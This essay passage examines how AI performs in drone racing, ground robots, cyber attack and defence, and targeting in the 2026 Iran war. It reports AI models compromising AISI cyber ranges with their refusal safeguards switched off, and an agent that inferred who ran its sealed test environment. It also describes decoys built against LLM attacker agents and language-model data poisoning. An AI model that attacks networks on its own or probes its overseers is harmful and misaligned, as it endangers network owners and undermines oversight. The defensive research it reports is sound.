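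By July, an AI program was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a special kit. James Valpiani, the DARPA manager responsible, said in DARPA's announcement (2026) that hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of a real war.

### Racing drones against people

Drone racing is a tougher test of perception because the drone has to work out where it is from its own camera, but the gates are marked and nobody is trying to deceive the camera. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won races against human champions in 2022, in an experiment that *Nature* published the following year. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* notes that those races took place in a controlled laboratory.

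In 2025 MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, won a competition outside the laboratory, in Abu Dhabi. The 966-gram drone had a single camera. It flew two laps of 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, about one gate every three-quarters of a second, and beat the times of three human former world champions.

The Delft team trained only the flying in simulation. The network that controlled the drone practised millions of times in a fast, simple physics simulator without images, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. A separate network found the gates in the real camera's images and estimated the drone's position. The team therefore didn't have to simulate realistic images, which is one of the hardest parts of closing the reality gap. This worked partly because a racing gate is a known object that is meant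 to be seen.

A human won the rematch in January 2026, when the world champion, MinChan Kim, beat an AI drone from another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). They were tied at four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. A TII researcher told Khaleej Times that a human pilot can recover after a collision but her team's drone can't. She added that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could make the aircraft lose control.

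A 5–4 result is too close to show who was better overall, and TII's drone had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap. But the crashes suggest that other aircraft make the task much harder. In a separate race between four AI drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished cleanly. None of them was trying to make the others crash, whereas an enemy would.

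### Why woods and stairwells are harder than sky

Open sky is fairly uniform, and engineers know the physics of flight well enough to simulate a fighter accurately. An aircraft at 10,000 feet can usually drift a metre off course without hitting anything. A ship on open water also has few obstacles and room to correct a mistake. Aircraft near the ground and ships near the coast lose much of this advantage, and a drone flying between trees has little more room for error than a truck.

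A ground vehicle has to predict what will happen when it touches things. Tall grass may hide a ditch, and a bush that looks solid may bend out of the way while a smaller stump stops the vehicle. In rubble, a slab that held one robot may tip under the next. Stairwells are dark, with tight turns and walls that block radio and satellite signals. Someone may also have closed a door or moved a cupboard since the last visit. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* describes land as arguably the most chaotic environment for autonomous machines and says ground robots tend to lag behind those at sea and in the air.

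Small weaknesses add up over a long drive. Suppose a vehicle gets past 99.9% of obstacles in simulation and 99% on real ground. On a route with 100 obstacles, it would finish about 90% of its simulated trips (0.999¹⁰⁰) but only 37% of its real ones (0.99¹⁰⁰). A remote operator who can take over at the difficult places closes much of that gap, if the radio link works there.

### A self-driving vehicle in combat

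DARPA set up the RACER programme to develop vehicles that drive themselves across rough country at speed. A slower Ukrainian vehicle, the TerMIT, has already gone into combat. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported on 2 December that soldiers of the Achilles drone brigade had used TerMITs with an AI navigation module on a mission in late August, over a route that took 17 hours. Most earlier ground robots in the war relied on remote control.

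Away from roads, the module looks for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles. It uses an obstacle's size and nature to judge whether it blocks the way, without needing to identify it as a fallen tree or a wrecked car. At night it uses a thermal camera. Following tracks gives the robot some of the benefit of local knowledge, because another driver has already tested the ground, but an enemy can also see the tracks and mine them.

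A simulator can't fully replace slow, local tuning. Tencore, the manufacturer, adapted the module's vision to the ground season by season. According to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026), the system first learned to tell vehicle tracks in snow from open ground, and in spring the engineers moved on to forest roads, tree belts and broken tracks. They are now teaching it to recognise obstacles and estimate the danger of mines.

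An operator from the brigade told LB.ua that the module helped on difficult terrain and where the connection was unstable. Without it, he said, a robot whose video link fails may stop in a dangerous place and be lost. The module is therefore useful even if a person still does much of the driving.

It is less clear how independent the vehicles were. According to LB.ua, the module is mainly meant to continue a mission after the vehicle loses contact with its operator and can no longer determine its position. But Tencore told Militarnyi that it was still working on movement without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most missions its customers had asked for required this. The company has not published how often the operator took over in August or how many vehicles failed.

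Tencore called the mission the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. That is doubtful, since the Ukrainian news site Novynarnia also cites a report that the Khartiia unit's AI-equipped robot had covered 20 kilometres by itself in combat conditions. Soldiers evidently find the module useful and want more of them. Tencore had delivered over 20 by November and was preparing 210 more. In December it made the module standard on new TerMIT vehicles and called it an operator-assistance system, according to LB.ua's *Tencore інтегрує модулі AI KIT у базову комплектацію всіх нових НРК TerMIT* (2026).

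### Easy pictures that strong models misread

Larger and more capable models could make robots better at judging a scene, but even the best general models sometimes misread simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

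The 73% is the share of errors that were visual, not the share of all answers. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. If a model is right 97% of the time and 73% of its mistakes are visual, only about 2% of its answers are visual mistakes. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

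The best five models averaged 86% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on each of four tries. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The higher real figure suggests that models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. A defender might be able to exploit a scene that a machine misreads every time, but engineers can also fix a repeatable error more easily once they know about it.

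Other tests from autumn 2026 gave mixed results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, often because the model had missed a decisive visual clue. But in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 86% of questions about which objects counted as near another, compared with 71% for people. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions, but it is evidence that people don't always judge space better.

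None of these tests put a model in a vehicle or on a drone. They don't measure how often a terminal guidance system loses track of a truck, because that system does one narrow task on a stream of images and may use a thermal camera. They are more relevant to a headquarters that asks a general model to describe a drone photograph. Such a model may miscount the vehicles in the photograph even if it can do difficult mathematics.

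## Does knowing one's own computer network protect a defender in the same way?

An AI program that attacks a computer network avoids most of the reality gap that robots face, because it doesn't have to deal with physical conditions such as mud, fog or stairwells. The attacker can install the same software as the target and practise on it, and what works on the copy will often work on the original. But the people who run a network know things about it that an outsider doesn't, and they can change it far more easily than an army can change terrain.

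### What corresponds to terrain

The layout of a network determines which machines can connect to which, much as roads and walls determine where troops can go. Each account gives access to some machines and not others. Each software version has its own flaws, some of which attackers already know. Logs record who connected to what and when.

An intruder usually gets onto one machine first, then explores the network, obtains accounts with more privileges and works towards whatever is valuable. Most of this happens on systems the defender owns. The defender can close a connection in seconds, move a server overnight and record almost every step the intruder takes.

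Local knowledge of a network is largely knowledge of what is normal there. An attacker can't learn from a copy of the software that the payroll clerk never works at night, or that one old server holds the company's designs. This knowledge also makes alarms more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network logs a million events a day and 100 of them come from an intruder. A detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of everything else. About 1,000 of its 1,090 flags are false, so 8% are real. If staff who know the network can rule out harmless causes, such as the nightly backup, and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the share of real flags rises to 47%.

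### Do defenders know what they run?

Many organisations lack this knowledge of their own networks. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists as an open research problem how to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to its systems. The NCSC's eight-point plan begins with finding out what the organisation has exposed to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the energy sector still runs old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, which include phishing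 and the misuse of valid accounts.

Two American exercises in 2026 show the difference between having good logs and acting on them. The US cyber agency, CISA, sent a human "red team", hackers who test an organisation with its permission, against a government services body and a water utility at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the utility's staff caught the first malicious file and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, the red team got in through a web application that still used default passwords. The real warnings were hidden among thousands of false alarms, and nobody responded. The red team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

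Accounts differ on how well the utility did after that. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility quickly stopped the attempts from going further, while IntelFusions says the team took over the system that controls Windows accounts at both organisations. The accounts might differ because red-team exercises sometimes let the attackers continue after the defenders catch them, to test the rest of the network.

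### A hardened network with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. It spent five months on its hardest range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range had strong security controls and, unlike earlier ones, no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

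Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. A model could succeed 12 times in a row without being perfectly reliable, but one with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

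The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The range ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alerts. Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but weaker evidence of whether they can break in from outside.

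The setup error also suggests that defenders can misjudge their own networks. A specialist security company helped to build Zero Energy and the NCSC helped to review its design, but the network still gave access that its builders hadn't intended. It was also small and new, with none of the clutter that a real company's network accumulates over the years. If experts can misjudge a network like that, a hospital's staff can easily misjudge one that their predecessors built over two decades.

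The models, by contrast, were given an objective but no description of how to reach it, and worked out the rest by experiment. An AI agent can learn a lot about its surroundings even when nobody asks it to attack anything. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

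An active security team could change the result a great deal. If a team had a 20% chance each hour (an invented figure) of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, the intruder would have about a 3% chance (0.8^15.4) of surviving for 15.4 hours. It would have about a 31% chance of surviving for 5 hours and 18 minutes, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Faster models would therefore gain more against a watched network than against an unwatched one. The calculation assumes that the intruder doesn't try to avoid detection. Intruders had little reason to try in AISI's earlier ranges, which carried no penalty for setting off alerts.

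Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. Help Net Security reports that he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

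Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the challenges in the first three groups. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

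### What attackers were doing in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, attacks had not yet risen to match the new models, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models to probe and attack networks. Developers had made these programs for testing an organisation's own defences, but attackers paired them with cheap open models or stolen access to commercial ones.

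The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency said established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though future ones might be quieter. An agency's sample tends to leave out attacks that nobody notices, so attackers may be somewhat quieter and more original than this one suggests.

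These attackers mostly lacked models as strong as the ones that broke Zero Energy, so the NCSC's finding is a better guide to 2026 than to 2027. Haigh expects open models to reach comparable skills during 2027, because they have recently trailed the best closed models by four to six months. Following good practice is also harder than it sounds, because an organisation can't update a server it has forgotten, and a program that can keep searching may well find that server.

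### Decoys inside the network

Defenders can plant false targets in a network much more cheaply than an army can build dummy tanks. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, and a honeytoken is bait such as a fake password. Honest users have no reason to touch either, so an alarm from one is far more likely to indicate a real intrusion than an alarm about a strange login. Decoys therefore reduce the defender's false alarms in a network, whereas their main effect on a battlefield is to give the attacker more false alarms.

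Designers of honeypots have long had to choose between making a decoy convincing and keeping it safe, because an intruder might take over a realistic system and use it. *SoK* (Bridges and Mitchell, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the hope that language models could ease this problem by imitating a real system's responses.

*Perry* (2025) tested decoys against an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The attacker stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them, across three arrangements. It spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys. The drop in thefts could be luck. If decoys made no difference, two successes distributed at random among the 40 trials would both fall in the ten without decoys about 6% of the time. The wasted commands are stronger evidence, because they occurred in all three arrangements.

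Newer work uses the defender's inside knowledge more directly. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads an application's source code and plans decoys to suit it. Once a visitor's behaviour confirms it is an attacker, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The researchers tested this against ARTEX, the framework that the NCSC says is getting the most attention, on 40 known web vulnerabilities and 20 new ones. Every attack that worked hit the copy instead of the real application. The method depends on recognising the attacker in time, so a quieter one might reach the real application before the router acts.

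If a defender replaces a weak real password with a fake one, an attack may fail because the weak password is gone, so a test of that change can overstate how much decoys help. *Optional Traps* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing a network where the weakness has been fixed with one where it has been fixed and decoys added. It also tests a defence that revokes access when an alert goes off, so it comes closer than AISI's ranges to testing attacks against an active defender.

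Attackers may learn to expect decoys, as the Marines' opponents could have learned to expect somersaults. *Rouxii* (2026) gives an AI attacker explicit knowledge of how deception works. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 130 professional red-teamers, in which suspicion alone slowed people down. Those who heard that decoys might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably tell which systems were fake. An AI agent may not react the same way, and wasted attempts set it back less than they would a person.

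### Defenders with the same models

A defender can also use an AI attacker to study its own network. AISI ran frontier models against a separate copy of its research platform, which held no real data, to look for ways an intruder on one researcher's machine could gain wider access. An army, by contrast, can't rehearse on an exact copy of its own terrain. Software makers can also search for flaws before attackers find them. According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 22 in a slightly earlier version with an older model. Mozilla's technology chief concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

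That argument is strong for software that one company maintains and updates for millions of users. It is weaker for a water utility, where someone must install the update without stopping the pumps. Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, mainly because an automated defence might break something the organisation depends on. An attacker doesn't mind if a failed attempt crashes a server. Chismon recommends starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often means the software advises a person and changes nothing itself.

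The British government plans a national system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. RUSI's commentary on AI and hacking gives a reason for cautious optimism. Easy hacking tools also caused alarm in the 2000s, but serious defenders adopted them for their own testing. According to the commentary, much of the danger comes before defenders adapt. How long that takes this time depends partly on how fast organisations replace old systems, which AI can speed up only to a degree.

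### The two kinds of ground compared

| | Physical battlefield | Computer network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A drone (about $5,000 for a Hornet), or soldiers' lives | From about a dollar to a few hundred dollars of computing, though a failure may set off an alarm |
| Speed of feedback | Minutes to months, and rubble may hide the result | Often seconds, with a clear result |
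| Copying of skill | Software copies at once, but aircraft, crews and knowledge of the ground don't | The whole attacker copies, and open models soon follow the best closed ones |
| Training data | Scarce, and tied to a place, a season and the enemy's current disguise | Plentiful for common software, but the details of one network are private |
| Defender's power to change the ground | Hours for nets, years for tunnels | Seconds to close a connection, but years to replace an old system |
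| Physical limits | Weather, weight, fuel, range and rock | Computing power and time, and a machine with no connection is very hard to reach |

The lowest cost figures come from The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A full attempt at an easier AISI range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model. For the price of one Hornet, an attacker could make more than 4,000 of the cheapest attempts. These would not be as good as the more expensive attempts, but even a success rate of one in a thousand would produce about four successes if the attempts were independent and the defender changed nothing between them.

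Hacking gives fast feedback, and little is lost when an attempt fails, which also explains much of why AI has advanced faster at hacking than at driving through woods. Defenders can compensate by changing the network, but they can do so safely only if they know what depends on each connection.

### Where the two meet

An AI-enabled weapon runs on computers, so its owner has a network to defend as well as a front line. The NCSC warns that the use of AI in critical infrastructure has given attackers more targets, including in military networks, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Troops who rely on dispersion are particularly exposed to such attacks. A hundred soldiers scattered along several tree lines are hard to find from the air, but an enemy who breaks into a shared digital map of their positions can find them all at once. Hacked street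 cameras would also give an attacker views that no drone could safely get.

Attacks on networks can also have physical effects, because industrial control systems run pumps, valves and power stations. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulation of such a system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had completed it. AISI's earlier ranges, like Zero Energy, had no active defenders.

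Jamming does the opposite, using physics to defeat software. In clear air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is 200 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot, and both transmit with equal power on the same frequency, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000/200)² = 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. Better hacking doesn't change that ratio, though terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables avoid the problem.

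Either side can feed the other false data. AISI reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than people had believed. That research was on language models, but target recognisers have a similar weakness because armies retrain them on video of an enemy who chooses what to show the camera. An attacker could also send false sightings to a service such as eVorog, Ukraine's chatbot for civilian reports.

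People who know the physical ground can detect some of these lies, as a drone crew in Pokrovsk did when it received a false satellite position. Someone who lives beside a road can say that no column of trucks passed that morning, even if the map on the screen shows one.

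## When does finding and hitting more targets win a war, and would stronger AI change that?

An army can find and hit far more targets than its enemy and still not get what it went to war for. People who expect AI to win wars seldom spell out why it should, but the argument needs something like three premises:

1. AI finds targets faster than people can.
2. Faster finding lets an army destroy forces faster than the enemy can repair or replace them.
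3. Enough destruction makes the enemy surrender or collapse.

The 2026 war with Iran tests all three, because the attackers had AI targeting software, controlled much of the airspace and struck rapidly. *23.000 napadov, a Iran še ni na kolenih*, a Slovenian news article that draws on Al Jazeera, reports more than 23,000 American and Israeli strikes in under 40 days.

### When the target list runs out

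AI sped up the processing of targets in Iran, but the pace of American strikes fell. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS found that after the tenth day it settled at 300–500 targets a day, according to a summary of their analysis published in March by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. American forces were saving long-range missiles that cost up to about $3.5 million each, and aircraft needed maintenance. The analysts also thought the original target list had run out. Staff had to identify and check each new target and plan the attack.

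Suppose an attacker has 6,000 prepared targets, finds 200 new ones a day and can strike 800 a day (all invented numbers). The list lasts ten days, and after that the attacker can strike only 200 targets a day. Doubling strike capacity to 1,600 a day would empty the list in a little over four days, but the attacker would still be limited to 200 strikes a day afterward unless it found new targets faster.

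By April, American officials were telling Politico that few military sites were left that bombing alone could deal with, according to UNIAN. One former official said the remaining missiles were probably in hardened bunkers, since otherwise they would already have been destroyed.

When Admiral Cooper said in July that targets were "mostly exhausted" (Güngör, *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*, 2026), he meant the list for a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ynetnews' *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. About 20% of the targets from the main campaign, Operation Epic Fury, remained. Cooper advised stopping because he saw no purpose in further limited strikes unless the United States returned to full-scale war. President Trump paused the bombing on 24 July.

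### Destruction against recovery

Suppose strikes destroy 5% of a defender's launchers each day, while crews repair or dig out five. A force of 200 launchers loses ten on the first day and regains five. It keeps shrinking until losses equal repairs, which happens at 100 launchers:

launchers that remain = launchers restored per day ÷ share destroyed per day

If better software doubles the share destroyed to 10%, the force settles at 50, which is a large improvement, but it never reaches zero while repairs continue. Forces that take years to replace do much worse. Iran, for example, could not rebuild warships in a few weeks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that it no longer had a navy, only small armed boats that harassed ships and sometimes dropped mines.

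Whether 50 launchers matter depends on what the defender needs them for. Closing a shipping lane takes very little firepower. The Strait of Hormuz used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that the shipping analysts Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. That is fewer than one a day, but oil still cost well over 30% more than before the war. The White House says the strait is open, and oil exports from the Gulf have rebounded, but Kpler says attacks are at their highest since May.

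In July Cooper said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. He may well have been right despite the November attacks, because Iran has had four months to recover since the pause. The attacks therefore don't show that continuous bombing would have failed.

But continuous bombing would have been hard to sustain. General Caine privately warned that shortages of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, could leave American troops and allies exposed. Ynetnews' *'Too much, for too long'* (2026) reported in August that senior commanders thought the war was straining troops, ships and weapons stockpiles, and weakening American readiness in Europe and Asia. Faster targeting can worsen such shortages by using up munitions sooner, though better aim saves some.

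### From destruction to surrender

The Times of Israel's *From nukes to Hormuz* compared American aims with results after six months of war. The right-hand column of this table is a rough judgement of how much difference better targeting could have made.

| American aim | Where it stood in the second half of 2026 | Could finding and hitting more targets achieve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy Iran's navy and air force | Mostly achieved | Yes |
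| Destroy its missiles and missile industry | Badly damaged, but Iran could still attack | Perhaps, if weapons could reach the deep bases |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz, an aim added during the war | Contested | Only if almost no attacks got through |
| Keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon | About 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, probably buried under three bombed sites | No, someone has to remove it or Iran has to give it up |
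| End its support for allied armed groups | Hezbollah still refused to disarm | No |

Experts say seizing the uranium without Iran's permission would be dangerous and require a sizable force of American troops. Airstrikes can bury the material deeper, which makes it harder for Iran to use, but they can't remove it.

The attackers' aims also affected how hard Iran resisted. *Six months of war* (2026), a New York Times analysis reprinted by Business Standard, reports that Trump told Iranians on the first day of the war that "the hour of your freedom is at hand". A government has little reason to give in if it expects to lose power by doing so. The strikes killed Khamenei and many senior officers, but others replaced them, and the new leaders equate their own survival with the nation's.

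Suzanne Maloney of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in August that Iran had "come out stronger than before". This makes more sense for Iran's hold over the strait and its standing with its neighbours than for its armed forces, where it is hard to accept. Some of those neighbours were trying to renew ties with Iran even though it had bombed them months earlier.

The political outcome is still open. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that an April ceasefire led to a memorandum of understanding in June, which soon broke down over the strait. On 4 December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Trump argues that he needs no deal because an American naval blockade is choking Iran's economy. US Central Command said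 in November that the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion of oil exports. If the blockade eventually forces Iran to give way, it will have done so mostly by using warships to stop tankers, which are easy to find, like the lorries on Ukraine's R-280 highway.

Vietnam and Afghanistan ended worse for the United States. In Vietnam, holding territory meant little, so American officials measured progress by counting enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and cites a study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. It also retells a joke from the time, in which Pentagon officials feed all their data into a computer, ask when they will win, and get the answer "You won in 1965." American combat troops left in 1973,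 and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later.

The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan within about two months in 2001, but they regrouped, partly across the border in Pakistan, and retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. Gallitelli notes that the Pentagon was still counting insurgents killed and operations completed, and cites the strategist David Kilcullen's objection that such numbers don't measure whether people support the government or whether it can govern. Image-recognition software could not have made villagers trust the government in Kabul, though it might have corrected the truck counts in Laos.

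Destroying targets does sometimes make an enemy give in, as when Iraq's army left Kuwait in 1991 and Yugoslavia gave up Kosovo in 1999. In both cases the attackers wanted one piece of territory, and the rulers who gave it up were still in power afterwards. North Vietnam and the Taliban were fighting over who would govern a whole country. They could win without defeating the American army, as long as they kept fighting until American voters and politicians no longer supported the war.

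Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Irregular Warfare*, expected AI's effect to depend mainly on the type of war. They thought it could transform conventional wars between states but would change irregular ones only gradually. Iran has fought both kinds, beginning with massed missiles and later using mines and small boats.

### One man in Caracas

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is the best recent example of good intelligence and a fast strike achieving a political aim. On 3 January 2026, American special forces landed in Caracas and seized him and his wife from a bunker. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the troops had Maduro within four minutes of landing, and credited a "flawless intelligence picture" that the agency had built on cyber operations (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s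 Maduro*). Ellis was praising his own agency, but the troops must have known fairly precisely where Maduro was to reach him that quickly.

AI's role in the US raid on Venezuela is unclear. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Palantir's software, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026). In September, a White House correspondent reported that a court ruling had confirmed Claude's involvement, but Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, says its specific function remains undisclosed. Claude may have done anything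 from helping plan the raid to summarising documents, despite the headline's claim of a "key role".

The aim suited a raid. The target was one man rather than a force that could disperse, and information about his location had to be right for only a few minutes. The troops then left, so they had no ground to hold and no population to govern.

A targeting system can help find a president, but it can't determine what the successor does. In Venezuela, the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and dealt with Washington. In early December Trump boasted that the United States had "won the war in Venezuela in one day" and said it could end the war with Iran very quickly. The comparison is weak, because Iran kept fighting after the attackers removed its leader at the start of the war.

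### The case that stronger AI removes the defender's advantage

Much of the evidence from Iran and Ukraine concerns a few expensive sensors and narrowly trained models. Someone who expects much stronger AI can argue that technology can overcome each of the defender's protections.

An attacker can counter launchers that appear only briefly by watching constantly. If a small drone searches a square kilometre a minute, checking every spot in Iran every six minutes would take about 275,000 drones in the air at once, one for every six square kilometres. Batteries run out, so the attacker would need several times that number in total. Production on that scale is conceivable, since Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and much of Iran is too steep or too soft for a missile truck, which reduces the area to search. The harder problems are getting short-range drones far inland and keeping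 them supplied.

Models that generalise better would lose less accuracy in snow or on unfamiliar ground, and faster retraining would help them recognise new disguises. If retraining took two hours instead of a week, a model would be out of date about 1% of the time against a defender who repainted every seven days. Robots could also enter tunnels and buildings through their entrances, so they wouldn't have to break through 70 metres of granite as a bomb does.

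*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, supports the part of this case about mass production. It examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against defence.

The study models the effect of quantity with Lanchester's equations, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its size. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic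 fighter, so three robotic fighters would cost about 64% as much as one J-20.

That calculation assumes that everyone can see and aim at everyone else, which is more realistic in open sky than in a wood. Lanchester had another equation for forces that fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding. In it, a force's strength grows only in proportion to its size, so extra numbers help much less than they would if the force could see its enemy. Under this equation, the jets would win easily, by 2,700 to 950.

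Grossman and Goldman (2026) make a broader optimistic case in *From Data to Victory*, published by the National Defense University. They urge armies to seek "analytic superiority", which means being better than the enemy at collecting data, building models and putting them into weapons, while stopping the enemy from doing the same. They point to a system that the National Security Agency took to Iraq in 2007. It combined intercepted signals and satellite images with documents from raids and reports from people on the ground, and got information to troops in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks.

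That is evidence that better analysis helps against an irregular enemy. But some of the most useful data came from soldiers who had entered houses, and an air campaign collects very little data of that kind. Grossman and Goldman also call the lack of large amounts of high-quality data a fundamental limitation in warfare, and warn that an enemy can attack every step from data collection to deployment.

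An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post goes further, arguing that the main difficulty has shifted from collecting information to understanding it in time, so the force that sees, understands, decides and acts first will "increasingly hold the decisive advantage". This fits a Ukrainian headquarters with 50,000 video streams a month quite well, but it fits the search for a launcher inside a mountain poorly, because nobody has any video of the launcher to understand.

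### When the information isn't there

Bayes' rule shows a limit on what stronger AI can infer from the same evidence. Under the rule, an analyst updates a belief by multiplying its odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. If the analyst thinks there is an even chance that a sealed tunnel holds launchers, and a satellite photograph of the entrance would look the same either way, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay even, no matter how powerful the computer is.

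Stronger AI could find clues that people miss, such as tyre marks, heaps of dug-out rock or a change in electricity use, which would move the multiplier away from 1. So the line between scarce information and scarce processing moves as models improve, but physical barriers limit how far. If each metre of rock halved a radar signal, 70 metres would weaken it by a factor of about 10²¹, and no software can recover a signal that faint from the noise. Leaves weaken signals much less, and some radar wavelengths pass through them, so forests are likely to lose their value as hiding places sooner than tunnels.

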